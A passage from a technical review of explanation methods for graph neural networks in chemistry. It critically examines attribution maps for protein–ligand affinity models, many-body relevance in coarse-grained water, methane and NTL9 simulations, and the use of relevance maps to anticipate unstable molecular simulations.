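*Layer-wise relevance propagation of InteractionNet explains protein–ligand interactions at the atom level* (Cho, Lee and Choi, 2020) describes a network that uses two graphs of the same complex. One contains the chemical bonds within each molecule. The other connects every ligand atom to every protein atom within 5 ångströms of any part of the ligand. The network passes messages along the bonds and then along the connections between the molecules. LRP sends the predicted affinity back through both steps to the atoms.

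Cho and colleagues compared the resulting maps by eye with the hydrogen bonds and water-repelling contacts that standard geometric rules identify, for three complexes chosen from those whose affinity the network had predicted accurately. In one complex, the ligand is symmetrical, with a phosphate group at each end. One phosphate sits inside the pocket and forms six hydrogen bonds, and the other points out into the water. InteractionNet's map coloured only the phosphate in the pocket red, while the map of an older network, PotentialNet, coloured both. Neither map showed the five expected contacts in the middle of the ligand. In another complex, InteractionNet's map coloured all four nitrogens in a ring system red, although only two form hydrogen bonds.

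The phosphate example is hard to reconcile with the published equations, which connect every ligand atom to the same protein atoms with equal weight, whatever the distance. Every ligand atom therefore receives the same message from the protein, and two phosphates with identical atoms and bonds should get identical relevance. The difference on the map must have another cause, such as input data that described the two phosphates differently or software that departs from the equations. The example is weak evidence that the network distinguished the phosphate in the pocket from the other one.

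The network's accuracy is also a reason for doubt. Its typical error was 1.321 p$K$ units with both graphs and 1.379, just 4 percent larger, with only the chemical bonds. The bonds-only version still had information about which protein atoms were near the ligand, but it could not pass messages between the two molecules.

### Counting the most important edges

Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, examined many complexes rather than inspecting a few maps. They trained six graph networks on PDBbind and scored every edge with EdgeSHAPer, which estimates Shapley values. For each complex, they took the 25 edges with the largest absolute scores and counted how many lay within the ligand, within the protein or between the two.

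They did this separately for 533 complexes with low affinity (p$K$ below 6), 698 with medium affinity (6.5 to 7.5) and 615 with high affinity (above 8). The table shows the average percentages of ligand edges and of contact edges, which connect the two molecules. The figures in brackets are not error margins but results from a second method, GNNExplainer, which trains a mask to find a small part of the graph that is most informative about the prediction.

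| Network | Ligand edges, average | Contact edges, low affinity | Contact edges, medium | Contact edges, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.9 (50.9) | 20.2 (25.2) | 27.0 (45.8) | 22.4 (53.2) |
| GAT | 65.6 (63.5) | 16.8 (26.0) | 28.2 (28.8) | 23.6 (30.8) |
| GIN | 59.5 (69.1) | 16.8 (24.1) | 26.8 (25.4) | 30.0 (22.2) |
| GINE | 62.3 (70.6) | 28.0 (18.5) | 28.8 (27.0) | 27.2 (29.4) |
| GraphSAGE | 69.2 (62.2) | 19.5 (22.1) | 22.6 (33.0) | 20.0 (35.0) |
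| GC-GNN | 44.8 (42.8) | 33.7 (40.8) | 45.4 (53.2) | 51.6 (58.2) |

Mastropietro and colleagues concluded that the networks relied strongly on memorised ligands. How well a ligand share of 70 percent supports this depends on how many of the available edges were ligand edges. *Toward Explainable Biomedical Deep Learning* (Mastropietro, 2024) reports that about 64 percent of all edges in the graphs were ligand edges, 6 percent protein edges and 30 percent contact edges. A random choice of 25 edges would therefore include about 16 from the ligand. With EdgeSHAPer, the average ligand share for five of the six networks was within six percentage points of the 64 percent expected by chance.

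The count is better evidence about the contacts. If a network relied mainly on how well the two molecules fit together, contact edges should be much more common among the top 25 edges than in the whole graph. In those five networks, they made up an average of 21 to 28 percent of the top 25, below the 30 percent expected by chance.

Highlighted ligand edges also don't prove memorisation, because a network that had learned a general rule, such as "larger ligands bind more strongly", would produce them too. A message from a protein atom can also enter the ligand through a contact and travel along the ligand's bonds, so a ligand edge may be highlighted because it passes on information about the protein.

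GC-GNN is the main counter-example. The share of contact edges among its top edges rose from 34 percent at low affinity to 52 percent at high affinity according to EdgeSHAPer, and from 41 to 58 percent according to GNNExplainer. The graphs had nearly the same proportion of contact edges in all three affinity ranges, so the rise must come from the network. For the drug vercirnon, which binds strongly to its receptor, GC-GNN's top edges were mostly contacts between water-repelling atoms. GraphSAGE's top edges for the same complex were mostly in the ligand, and the few contacts among them differed from GC-GNN's.

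For GCN and GIN, the conclusion depends on the attribution method, so anyone using only one method would misjudge how certain the results are. At high affinity, contacts made up 22 percent of GCN's top edges according to EdgeSHAPer and 53 percent according to GNNExplainer. With GIN, contacts became more important as affinity rose according to EdgeSHAPer, but not according to GNNExplainer.

Greater use of contacts didn't make GC-GNN more accurate. Its typical error at high affinity was 1.62 units, or about 40-fold, and four of the other five networks had slightly smaller errors. All six networks were much more accurate at medium affinity. GCN's error, for example, was 0.53 at medium affinity, 1.74 at low and 1.56 at high. This pattern would be expected if the networks often predict a value near the average.

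### Removing the contacts altogether

A year earlier, Volkov, Turk and colleagues (2022), in *On the Frustration to Predict Binding Affinities from Protein-Ligand Structures*, had reached a similar conclusion without heat maps. They described each complex by three separate graphs, one each for the ligand, the protein's binding site and the contacts between them, and trained a network on every combination. They tested the networks on a standard set of 257 complexes and on 3,386 complexes released after the training data. Volkov (2023), in *Design and application of deep learning methods to structure-based drug design*, gives the correlations between predicted and measured affinities:

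| Information used | Standard test | Newer complexes |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts only | 0.687 | 0.538 |
| Protein only | 0.725 | 0.570 |
| Ligand only | 0.749 | 0.611 |
| Protein and ligand | 0.812 | 0.645 |
| Protein, ligand and contacts | 0.813 | 0.652 |
| Average of the five most similar ligands | 0.663 | 0.509 |
| Average of the five most similar proteins | 0.547 | 0.310 |

A network that was not given the protein did better than one given only the contacts, and adding the contacts to the other two graphs made almost no difference. The last two rows use no network, only the average measured affinity of the most similar training examples. Averaging over similar ligands works nearly as well as the contact network. Volkov and colleagues concluded that memorisation accounts for much of the networks' success.

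The researchers considered other explanations. A completely enclosed ligand has roughly the shape of its pocket, so its graph might reveal the contacts indirectly. But networks trained separately on more and less enclosed ligands could still predict affinity from one molecule alone. The contact graphs were also at a disadvantage because they were much simpler than the other two. When the researchers included contacts up to 6 ångströms apart, the contact network's correlation on newer complexes rose from 0.538 to 0.607, about the same as the ligand network's. Adding these richer contact graphs to the other graphs still didn't help. Contacts therefore contain information about affinity, but in PDBbind a network can get nearly all of it from the other graphs.

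Training a network without the contacts provides stronger evidence than a plausible heat map. InteractionNet's maps would look much the same if the network had learned only that certain nitrogen and oxygen atoms tend to raise affinity, because those are the atoms that form hydrogen bonds. But if the contacts were essential, removing them would have made the predictions much worse.

A convincing map of predicted binding can also mislead. *Development and evaluation of a deep learning model for protein–ligand binding affinity* introduced Pafnucy, a grid network, and concluded from an analysis of its features that the network "makes reliable predictions based on relevant features". According to the review *Structure-based, deep-learning models for protein-ligand binding affinity prediction*, this analysis included removing small boxes from the grid, which revealed hydrogen bonds and other key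 contacts. But when Volkov and colleagues ran Pafnucy, its correlation fell from 0.773 on the standard test to 0.456 on the newer complexes.

The retraining experiment shows that a network can do without the contacts, but a network that receives them might still use them. Edge scores describe what a trained network does, but they depend on the attribution method and the number of edges of each kind. Since the two approaches have different weaknesses, the same mistake is unlikely to explain both results. However, both studies used PDBbind, with largely the same training and test complexes, so they can't show whether networks trained on other data would behave the same way.

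### Newer predictors and unfamiliar proteins

If a network recognises only the ligand, it will predict the same affinity whichever protein the ligand is in. In 2025, Valsson, Warren and colleagues used a test based on this idea in *Narrowing the gap between machine learning scoring functions and free energy perturbation*, with 365 complexes in which the same ligands appear with several different proteins. Predictions from their graph network, AEV-PLIG, had a correlation of 0.86 with measured affinities on a standard benchmark but only 0.37 on this test, where it still did best of the networks they compared.

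They also tested AEV-PLIG on series of similar ligands for the same protein, which chemists typically compare when improving a drug. Its average correlation was 0.41, which rose to 0.59 when they added computer-generated complexes to the training data. A slow physical simulation of the same ligands reached 0.68. The extra data closed much of the gap, but the higher correlation doesn't show which contacts the network had learned to use.

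Mastropietro and colleagues found little sign that networks memorise proteins, but their method was poorly suited to detecting memorisation. Few of the edges were protein edges, and an atom's own properties can reach the output without passing along any edge. Volkov and colleagues' protein-only network had already performed well, and *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) found that familiarity with the protein matters a great deal for newer models.

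They tested Boltz-2 and Nesso-1, two of a recent class of models that predict both a complex's structure and its affinity. They grouped proteins into families by similarity and counted each family's structures in PDBbind. For Nesso-1, the correlation between predicted and measured affinities was 0.45 higher in families with more than 300 structures than in families with only one. A simple model trained without data from the test protein's family showed no such advantage. In families with at most five structures, the simple model scored higher than Nesso-1 (0.411 against 0.324). It also scored higher than Boltz-2, but that comparison covered only 189 complexes and the difference could be due to chance.

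The number of structures in PDBbind is only a proxy for what these models were trained on, and rare families may be harder for other reasons. In one experiment on predicted poses, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues gave Boltz-2 a set of related protein sequences as additional input. Its success rate rose from 2 to 46 percent on 50 proteins from single-structure families and stayed at 66 percent on 50 familiar proteins. Much of the failure on unfamiliar proteins was therefore due to the lack of this information.

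So checking heat maps on well-studied proteins gives little evidence of how reliable they are for a new drug target. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark* (2026) makes larger checks possible by providing contact maps for about 100,000 pairs of proteins and ligands, covering six kinds of interaction. Instead of choosing three complexes to inspect, researchers can use these contact maps to measure how often a model's heat map highlights the real binding site. But a heat map can highlight the right site even if the model's affinity prediction doesn't depend on the contacts there.

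The same problem arises when researchers train a model to predict the contacts themselves. *LINKER* (2025) describes a network trained to predict which chemical groups of a ligand interact with which amino acids. The researchers compared its maps with contacts calculated from known structures, then used what the network had learned to predict affinity. The typical error was 1.47 units on a version of PDBbind designed to reduce overlap between training and test data, similar to the error of models built for affinity. Such a map can show a chemist where two molecules probably touch, but not whether a contact affects the predicted affinity.

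## Relevance of groups of atoms in models of molecular energy

Networks that predict binding give one affinity for one structure. Chemists use similar networks to simulate how molecules move, which takes a new prediction of the molecule's energy at every step. Arrangements with low energy are stable, and the force on each atom is the downhill slope of the energy with respect to the atom's position:

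$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

A molecular dynamics program calculates the forces on the atoms, moves them for about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeats. Quantum mechanics gives accurate energies but takes too long for most simulations. Traditional force fields are much faster. They add up simple formulas for bonds, angles and pairs of atoms, so a chemist can read off what each term contributes. A neural network can also learn effects that involve three or more atoms at once, but it returns only the total energy.

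### Why energy belongs to interactions

A 3D network usually connects two atoms if they are closer than a set distance, called the cutoff radius, whether or not they are chemically bonded. Each layer passes messages along these connections, so with a cutoff of 5 ångströms and three layers, an atom can influence another up to 15 ångströms away if atoms in between can relay the message. The strength of a connection usually fades smoothly to zero at the cutoff, because otherwise the energy would jump whenever an atom crossed it.

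After the last layer, the network typically calculates a number for each atom and adds these numbers up to get the energy. Colouring each atom by its number may be misleading, because training compares only the total with the correct energy. A network that splits −6 into −3 and −3 does as well as one that splits it into −5 and −1. *Machine Learning Force Field for Optimization of Isolated and Supported Transition Metal Particles* describes a network with this property and raises the possibility that the atomic energies are a mathematical artifact.

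There is also no physical rule for dividing an interaction's energy among the atoms involved. If two atoms attract each other, the energy of the attraction depends on the distance between them, so it belongs to the pair. Dividing it between the atoms poses the same problem as dividing the product $x_1x_2$ between its two factors. A map with one colour per atom still has to divide the energy, but a map that can also score pairs and triplets can assign it to the pair.

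### Following relevance from atom to atom

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues developed such a method, GNN-LRP, in *XAI for Graphs* (2020). In a graph network, every unit belongs to an atom. Ordinary LRP adds up all the relevance that reaches a unit, so the result doesn't show which atoms the relevance passed through. GNN-LRP keeps a separate score for each route through the atoms.

Suppose unit $j$ of atom $J$ sends a signal to unit $k$ of atom $K$ in the next layer. The size of the signal is

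$$z_{jk} = h_j\,w_{jk}\,\lambda_{JK}$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight between the two units, and $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the connection between the two atoms, which is zero beyond the cutoff. As in the basic LRP rule, $j$ gets back a share of $k$'s relevance in proportion to its signal:

$$p_{jk} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}$$

The sum covers the units of all atoms in the lower layer. An atom usually also has a connection to itself that preserves its information.

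A walk is the sequence of atoms that a signal passes through, one for each layer and one for the input. In a network with two layers, the relevance of the walk from $I$ through $J$ to $K$ is

$$R_{IJK} = \sum_{i \in I}\sum_{j \in J}\sum_{k \in K} p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the top layer. The shares that leave any unit add up to 1. Adding the scores of all walks therefore removes first $p_{ij}$ and then $p_{jk}$ from the formula and leaves the sum of the $R_k$, which is the prediction.

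Schnake and colleagues derived the method by asking how the output depends on the connections. If the network uses ReLU and has no added constants, the output near the actual input is a sum of products, each containing one connection strength from every layer. A product such as $\lambda_{IJ}\lambda_{JK}$, together with its coefficient, belongs to exactly one walk, and its value is that walk's relevance. This version uses only gradients, which can be noisy in deep networks. The researchers therefore replace each weight with

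$$w^+ = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

which gives positive weights a larger share. With $\gamma = 0$, the two versions agree exactly.

One test used film reviews, with a graph that connected words according to the grammar of the sentence. A model based on single words scored "like" and "pictures" as positive in a review that contained "didn't like" and "boring pictures". In the graph network, the walks for both combinations had negative relevance. In a deletion test, the researchers removed connections in order of relevance, highest first. The output fell faster with GNN-LRP than with a method that scores single words.

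When the nodes are atoms, a walk also has a length in space. Esders and colleagues use this length to measure how far apart atoms can be and still influence a prediction.

### A molecule with two atoms

In an invented example, a network with two layers predicts the energy of a molecule with two atoms, A and B. A walk has three positions, each of which can be A or B, so there are eight walks. The relevance is −2 for AAA, −1 for BBB and −0.5 for each of the six mixed walks (AAB, ABA, ABB, BAA, BAB and BBA). These relevances add up to the predicted energy, −6.

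An ordinary heat map gives each walk's relevance to the atom where the walk starts. Atom A gets AAA and three mixed walks, or −3.5, and atom B gets BBB and the other three, or −2.5. Grouping the walks by the atoms they visit gives a different picture:

| Grouping | A | B | A and B together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By starting atom | −3.5 | −2.5 | – | −6 |
| By atoms visited | −2 | −1 | −3 | −6 |

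The first row does not show that half of the energy belongs to the pair. If the two atoms exchanged no messages, AAA could be −3.5 and BBB −2.5, and the ordinary heat map would look the same. In that case, moving the atoms apart would not change the predicted energy.

GNN-LRP divides up the energy of a single arrangement of atoms, so the pair's −3 is not the energy needed to separate the two atoms. Pulling them beyond the cutoff would remove the mixed walks, but it could also change the relevance of AAA and BBB, because the activations inside the network would change.

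### The cost of counting walks

If $n$ atoms are all within the cutoff of each other, a network with $L$ layers has $n^{L+1}$ walks. Five atoms and seven layers give 390,625. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) avoids computing each walk separately. Calculating $ab + ac$ takes two multiplications, but $a(b + c)$ takes only one. In the same way, the method adds up the relevance that reaches an atom from all the atoms in the chosen group before passing it down another layer. The result is the sum over all walks that stay inside the group, and the work grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of exponentially.

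They timed both approaches for groups of five nodes in artificial graphs:

| Layers | Adding up single walks | Pooling at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 5 | 6.1 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| 7 | 142 seconds | 0.010 seconds |

In the two-atom molecule, pooling gives −6 for the group of A and B, because it includes the walks that stay on one atom. Subtracting the −2 for A alone and the −1 for B alone leaves −3 for the pair. The same approach works for triplets, but one also has to subtract the pairs.

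Xiong and colleagues also suggest giving a group partial credit for walks that leave it. With a discount of one half for each step outside, atom A would get −3.125 instead of −2. In tests that added or removed nodes in order of relevance, the best discount varied with the task, so there is no single correct way to credit a group for walks it shares with other atoms.

A chemist may instead want to know which individual walks matter most. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents methods that find them quickly, without scoring every walk. The search is exact for walks through single units of the network but only approximate for walks through atoms, which are the ones a chemist would want.

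### Methane and water

*Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed use of GNN-LRP on energy. It studies simplified models of liquid methane and water, which save computation by replacing each molecule with a single bead at the position of its carbon or oxygen atom. These models leave out the hydrogen atoms but still have to account for their effects. Water molecules, for example, form hydrogen bonds in particular directions, which a model without hydrogens can represent only through the arrangement of several beads. Groups of three or more beads therefore tend to matter more in simplified models than in models with every atom.

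The researchers trained two networks, PaiNN and SO3Net, for each liquid. The networks learned to reproduce the forces on the beads, using data from simulations with all the atoms. Both networks use directions as well as distances, but SO3Net describes directions in more detail. PaiNN needed a larger cutoff to reproduce the structure of water. Simulations with each of the four trained networks matched the original simulations in how often pairs of molecules lie at each distance.

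Since the output is an energy, negative relevance means an interaction stabilises the liquid. For pairs of beads, the maps looked similar in both liquids. Relevance was strongly positive when two beads almost overlapped and faded to zero at the cutoff. In water, it was negative near the most common distance between neighbours. For methane, SO3Net's short cutoff nearly removed this negative relevance.

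This is what a physicist would expect, but it is fairly weak evidence that the maps are right. The fading at the cutoff is built into the networks. The repulsion was already likely given the simulations, because a model whose beads did not repel each other at short distances could hardly have reproduced the structure of the liquid.

The results for triplets are more informative. In methane, their relevance was close to zero. In water, it was positive for triplets packed closely together, probably because triplet interactions correct pair interactions that are too strong. It was most negative for triangles whose largest angle was about 50 to 60 degrees. Bonneau and colleagues connect these triangles with water molecules in the gaps of the tetrahedral pattern formed by hydrogen bonds.

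They checked the difference between the liquids by building models in which the energy depends only on pairs of beads, using Inverse Monte Carlo to match the distances between molecules. The methane model also reproduced the angles between neighbouring molecules, but the water model did not. So pairs are enough for methane but not for water, which agrees with the heat maps. This is the strongest check in the study because it uses neither the networks nor LRP, but it doesn't test whether the maps assign the right relevance to each angle.

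SchNet, a network whose messages use distances but not directions, worked well for methane but did not fully reproduce the structure of water. This also fits the conclusion that the arrangement of several molecules matters more in water than in methane, although SchNet can learn some effects of three or more beads by passing messages through several layers.

PaiNN and SO3Net produced mostly similar maps, so the patterns are unlikely to come from one network's architecture. Bonneau and colleagues conclude that both networks learned the same underlying energy. But the networks had the same training data, and the researchers explained both with GNN-LRP, so an error in the data or a bias in the attribution method could appear in both sets of maps.

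The models clearly disagreed only on some rare methane triplets with two beads just 3.15 ångströms apart. Repulsion should dominate at that distance, but PaiNN's model, unlike SO3Net's, gave these triplets negative relevance. PaiNN had very few such triplets to learn from in the training data. This flaw caused no visible problems in the simulations because the pair repulsion was about ten times as strong, but more training data on such triplets might help.

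Chemists have an older way to divide energy among groups. The contribution of a pair is the energy of the two beads together minus their energies alone:

$$\Delta E_{AB} = E(AB) - E(A) - E(B)$$

This gave noisy and uninformative results when applied to these networks. The networks learned from dense liquids, so two beads in empty space are unlike anything in their training data. GNN-LRP leaves the surrounding liquid in place.

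### How the grouping affects the result

Grouping the walks differently can change the colour of a map. In the 2024 preprint of the study, *Peering inside the black box* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues), each network had three layers, so each walk had four positions. A walk involving exactly three beads therefore had to visit one of them twice. The preprint separates walks that stay on a bead for two layers in a row, such as AABC, from walks that return to a bead later, such as ABCA. In water, the walks that stayed were mostly destabilising, while those that returned were stabilising. The published version adds the two kinds together and shows how their sum depends on the shape of the triangle the beads form.

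The published formula for a pair also leaves some doubt about which walks count towards it. Read literally, the formula includes walks that stay on one bead, which would give −6 instead of −3 for the pair in the two-atom example. The triplet formula would likewise include walks that involve only two beads. The results suggest that the researchers left such walks out, because methane's strong pair repulsion would otherwise have appeared in its triplets too.

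The scores also have no units. PaiNN and SO3Net use a smooth alternative to ReLU called SiLU, for which the LRP rules are only approximate, so the walks' relevance scores don't add up exactly to the energy. Bonneau and colleagues therefore scale the scores and compare their relative sizes. Their maps can show that triplets matter more in water than in methane, but unlike the invented example, they can't give the share of the energy that comes from triplets.

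### The protein NTL9

Bonneau and colleagues next studied NTL9, a small protein of 39 amino acids. When it folds, three strands of the chain form a sheet, and a helix packs against the sheet. The model represents each amino acid as one bead, with a bead type for each kind of amino acid. A fixed formula keeps the chain connected and prevents beads from overlapping, while a PaiNN network learns the rest of the energy. The training data consisted of about 2.4 million snapshots from simulations that included every atom.

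In the folded protein, most of the strongest pair interactions were between strands 1 and 3, and nearly all of these were stabilising. The strongest triplets held together the helix and the protein's overall shape. One pair in the sheet, a valine at position 3 and a glutamate at position 38, was destabilising. Valine repels water and glutamate carries an electric charge, and their side chains also repel each other in Martini 3, a widely used simplified force field. The beads contain no side chains, so the network must have learned the effect from the beads' types and movements. The model also leaves out the water, whose effects become part of the energy between beads, so these scores need not describe direct contact.

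NTL9 can fold along two pathways. Bonneau and colleagues compared the folded protein with a partly folded state from each pathway. In the first state, the interactions between strands 1 and 2 were weaker than in the folded protein, while those between strands 1 and 3 and those within the helix were about as strong. In the second state, only the interactions between strands 1 and 2 were intact. Earlier computer simulations had found the same two pathways.

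This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If two strands have not come together, their beads are far apart, and nearly any network with a cutoff would give them little relevance. A map of which beads are close together would show much of the same pattern. The researchers made such maps and found that relevance gave more detail, but no independent measurement confirms that detail.

They then tested two mutations by changing the type of one bead while leaving the structure as it was:

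- ILE4ASN replaces the isoleucine at position 4, which repels water, with asparagine, which attracts it and is about the same size. The map showed weaker interactions with all the water-repelling amino acids in neighbouring strands.
- LEU30PHE replaces the leucine at position 30 with the larger phenylalanine, in a place where the helix packs tightly against the sheet. The map showed a less stable helix. Some interactions between strands 1 and 3 also became weaker, although they did not involve the altered bead.

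The second result suggests that the network had learned more than a separate energy for each pair. If it had simply added up separate pair energies, only the pairs that include position 30 would have changed.

Laboratory studies had already found that both positions help to stabilise the folded protein, and that even a small change in the size of the side chain at position 30 is harmful. But Bonneau and colleagues compared only the direction of the effect, not its size, with these studies. They also chose both mutations because they expected them to disrupt the protein. The network had learned from a single protein sequence, so any replacement gives it an unfamiliar input, which might look less stable whatever the new amino acid is. A mutation known to be harmless would have been a useful control.

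The mutation maps also cover only the protein's folded state, whereas the stability measured in experiments depends on the difference in free energy between the folded and unfolded states, and a mutation can affect both. To predict stability, the researchers could have simulated the mutated protein and measured how much of the time it stayed folded.

For NTL9, every check compares the map with what the researchers expected from physics, earlier simulations or experiments. All of these checks are less independent than those that used pair-only models of methane and water.

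### Relevance for features that rotate

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, but it does change the direction from each atom to its neighbours. Many 3D networks therefore store vectors for each atom as well as ordinary numbers, and some also store more complex geometric features. The vectors and other geometric features rotate with the molecule. Networks with this property, such as PaiNN and SO3Net, are called equivariant.

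LRP is hard to apply to such features. An arrow has three components whose values depend on the choice of axes, so a rule that treats them as unrelated numbers can produce a different heat map when the molecule rotates. Equivariant networks also multiply an atom's features by functions of the direction to its neighbour. An LRP rule must specify how to divide the relevance of this product between its factors, as it must for attention weights and values in a language model.

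Ling, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining Equivariant Graph Networks via Improved Relevance Propagation*, derive rules for these operations. Their method, EquiGX, approximates each operation with a Taylor expansion, much as AttnLRP does for transformers, and passes relevance back through every layer to the input, including the atoms' positions. They report that EquiGX found the important geometric structures better than other methods on both artificial and real data. If the structures in the artificial data were planted, those data are the stronger test, for the same reason as with planted words and chemical fragments.

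### Explanations within a radius

A 3D network's most important connections may also be hard for a chemist to interpret, because most aren't chemical bonds. Ethane has eight atoms and seven bonds, but a cutoff of 10 ångströms connects all 28 pairs of atoms. Qu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RISE* that methods designed for graphs of bonds tend to pick out seemingly random connections in such a dense graph.

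They first tested whether nearby atoms matter more than distant ones. They sorted the connections in small molecules by distance into five groups of about equal size, removed one group at a time and measured the network's error. The table shows the results for polarisability, or how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons.

| Connections removed | Error of SchNet | Error of SEGNN |
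|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| Nearest fifth | 0.739 | 0.895 |
| Second nearest | 0.373 | 0.826 |
| Middle | 0.373 | 0.418 |
| Second farthest | 0.253 | 0.342 |
| Farthest fifth | 0.248 | 0.196 |

Removing the nearest connections increased the error most, but removing the farthest fifth still roughly doubled it, so distant atoms also mattered.

RISE gives each atom its own radius and keeps a connection only if the other atom lies within it. It then shrinks the radii to fit a total budget while trying to preserve the prediction. To make this possible with gradients, it gives the connection from atom $i$ to atom $j$ a strength of

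$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(r_i - d_{ij})}}$$

where $r_i$ is the radius of atom $i$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the atoms, and $k$ controls how sharply the strength falls from 1 to 0 at the radius.

In ethane, RISE assigned a radius of 1.532 ångströms to carbon and 1.171 to hydrogen. The carbon-carbon bond is 1.530 ångströms long and the carbon-hydrogen bonds are 1.095, so RISE kept only the seven bonds. Three other methods kept connections between atoms that are not bonded.

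The seven bonds that Qu and colleagues present as a chemically meaningful explanation are also the seven shortest distances in the molecule. A method that can only keep an atom's nearest neighbours will find these bonds at a suitable budget, whatever the network has learned. The result is plausible because of the method's design, so it reveals little about the network and can't count as evidence of faithfulness.

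The researchers also claim that RISE avoids a weakness of older methods, which optimise partial connections and then round them to 0 or 1. This claim holds only if $k$ is very large. The carbon–carbon bond lies only 0.002 ångströms inside the radius, so its strength would be 0.55 with $k = 100$ and 0.88 with $k = 1{,}000$, and rounding either value up to 1 could change the prediction.

A better test is how well the network predicts when it receives only the connections that an explanation keeps. For SchNet's predictions of the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule, RISE did much better than the alternatives:

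| Method | Connections kept | Error |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 44.1% | 0.596 |
| PGExplainer | 45.6% | 1.884 |
| GNNExplainer | 50.0% | 2.972 |
| LRI-Bernoulli | 44.1% | 6.087 |

PGExplainer trains a second network to choose the connections, while LRI-Bernoulli scores atoms and keeps the connections between high-scoring ones. RISE also had the lowest error in most other comparisons, which covered three networks and two collections of molecules. For one electronic energy predicted by SchNet, RISE was only about as good as GNNExplainer.

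The errors were often large even for RISE. On polarisability, RISE kept 77 percent of SchNet's connections and had an error of 1.430, about 12 times the error with all connections. Yet in the first experiment, removing the farthest 20 percent of connections gave an error of only 0.248. The experiments may differ in their details, but the gap suggests that shortening the cutoff equally for every atom could preserve this prediction better than RISE's individual radii. Qu and colleagues did not include this simple alternative in their comparison.

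The results for SEGNN were worse. With about half of the connections kept, RISE's error on polarisability was 15.557, compared with 0.110 for the full network. This input is so unlike the network's training data that the kept connections can hardly count as a sufficient explanation of the original prediction.

RISE also doesn't show whether an interaction raises or lowers the output. For example, it could keep the connection between valine 3 and glutamate 38 in NTL9, but it couldn't show that the two repel each other. Qu and colleagues have so far tested it only on small molecules. They note that proteins may be harder because distant parts of the chain can influence each other.

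## Heat maps as a warning of unstable molecular simulations

A network can predict energies and forces accurately on test data and still fail in a simulation. Small errors push the molecule into an arrangement unlike the training data. The predicted forces are less accurate there, so the errors grow until an atom breaks away. Esders and colleagues used relevance maps to look for networks at risk of this. They compared the maps with chemical expectations and also counted how many simulations failed, a check that the work on NTL9 lacked.

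### From walks to interaction strengths

Their maps start from GNN-LRP, which gives each walk through the atoms a relevance $R_W$. They turn this into a share of the total, ignoring signs:

$$p(W) = \frac{|R_W|}{\sum_{W'} |R_{W'}|}$$

The interaction strength of atoms $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the shares of all walks that visit both:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{W \ni i,j} p(W)$$

In the invented two-atom molecule from the previous section, the six mixed walks account for 3 of the 6 units of relevance, so the interaction strength is 0.5. Because the formula ignores signs, two walks with relevances of 5 and −5 count as a strong interaction even though their contributions to the energy cancel.

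The interaction range is the length of the longest walk that has at least 0.1 percent of the relevance:

$$\lambda = \max\{\, d(W) : p(W) \ge 0.001 \,\}$$

where $d(W)$ is the diameter of the smallest sphere that encloses the walk's atoms.

"Many-bodyness" measures how much the interaction strength varies between pairs of atoms that are equally far apart. If it varies a lot, the surrounding atoms presumably affect it. For all pairs at a distance of about $R$,

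$$\gamma(R) = \log_{10} \frac{P_{100}(R)}{P_{10}(R)}$$

where $P_{100}$ is the highest strength and $P_{10}$ is the strength that 10 percent of the pairs fall below. If these are 0.02 and 0.0002, the many-bodyness is 2. But the definition puts pairs of all elements together, so a difference between carbon–carbon and oxygen–hydrogen pairs also raises the score, even if the surrounding atoms have no effect.

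The interaction range passed a simple check on QM9, a collection of small organic molecules. A molecule's energy is roughly a sum of local contributions, while the energy of its highest occupied electron level (HOMO) depends on the whole molecule, so the range should be longer for the HOMO. In SchNet, the range was 4.1 ångströms for energy and 7.0 for the HOMO. In PaiNN, it was 3.9 and 7.0.

### Equal errors, unequal simulations

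For the simulations, Esders and colleagues trained networks on a small peptide with 42 atoms, Ac-Ala3-NHMe, which can fold and unfold. Their main comparison involves two PaiNN networks with three layers and a cutoff of 15 ångströms. This is longer than the molecule, so every atom exchanged messages directly with every other. One network had the usual smooth cutoff, which multiplies each message by a factor that falls to zero at the cutoff radius $r_c$:

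$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi r}{r_c}\right)$$

At 12 ångströms, for example, this factor is about 0.10. The other network had no such factor.

The models with and without the smooth cutoff had nearly equal typical force errors, at 0.163 and 0.159 kcal/mol/Å respectively, but their heat maps differed. Interaction strength fell steadily with distance in the model with the cutoff, while in the other it fell at first and then grew again at long distances. Chemists expect interactions to weaken as atoms move apart.

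The researchers then ran 30 simulations with each network, three from each of ten starting arrangements. Each simulation lasted a nanosecond, or two million steps, at 500 kelvin. They counted a simulation as failed if the energy went outside −200 to 200 kcal/mol, which usually meant an atom had broken away. One simulation failed with the smooth cutoff, and 24 failed without it.

The gap is too large to be due to chance in the simulations. But the 60 simulations tested only two networks, and testing several networks of each design would show how much the result depends on the training run. A jump in energy at the cutoff radius is unlikely to explain the failures, because no two atoms in the intact molecule are 15 ångströms apart. The growing long-distance interactions are therefore a plausible cause.

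They may still not be the cause, because removing the smooth cutoff changed both the map and the simulations, and it could have made the simulations unstable in some other way. An engineer who knew that the smooth cutoff was missing might also have expected trouble without seeing a map. The test detects only simulations that blow up, so it would miss a molecule that stays intact but spends its time in the wrong shapes.

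### One to five layers

Esders and colleagues also trained five PaiNN networks with one to five layers. They shortened the cutoff as they added layers, so that messages could travel up to 15 ångströms in every network.

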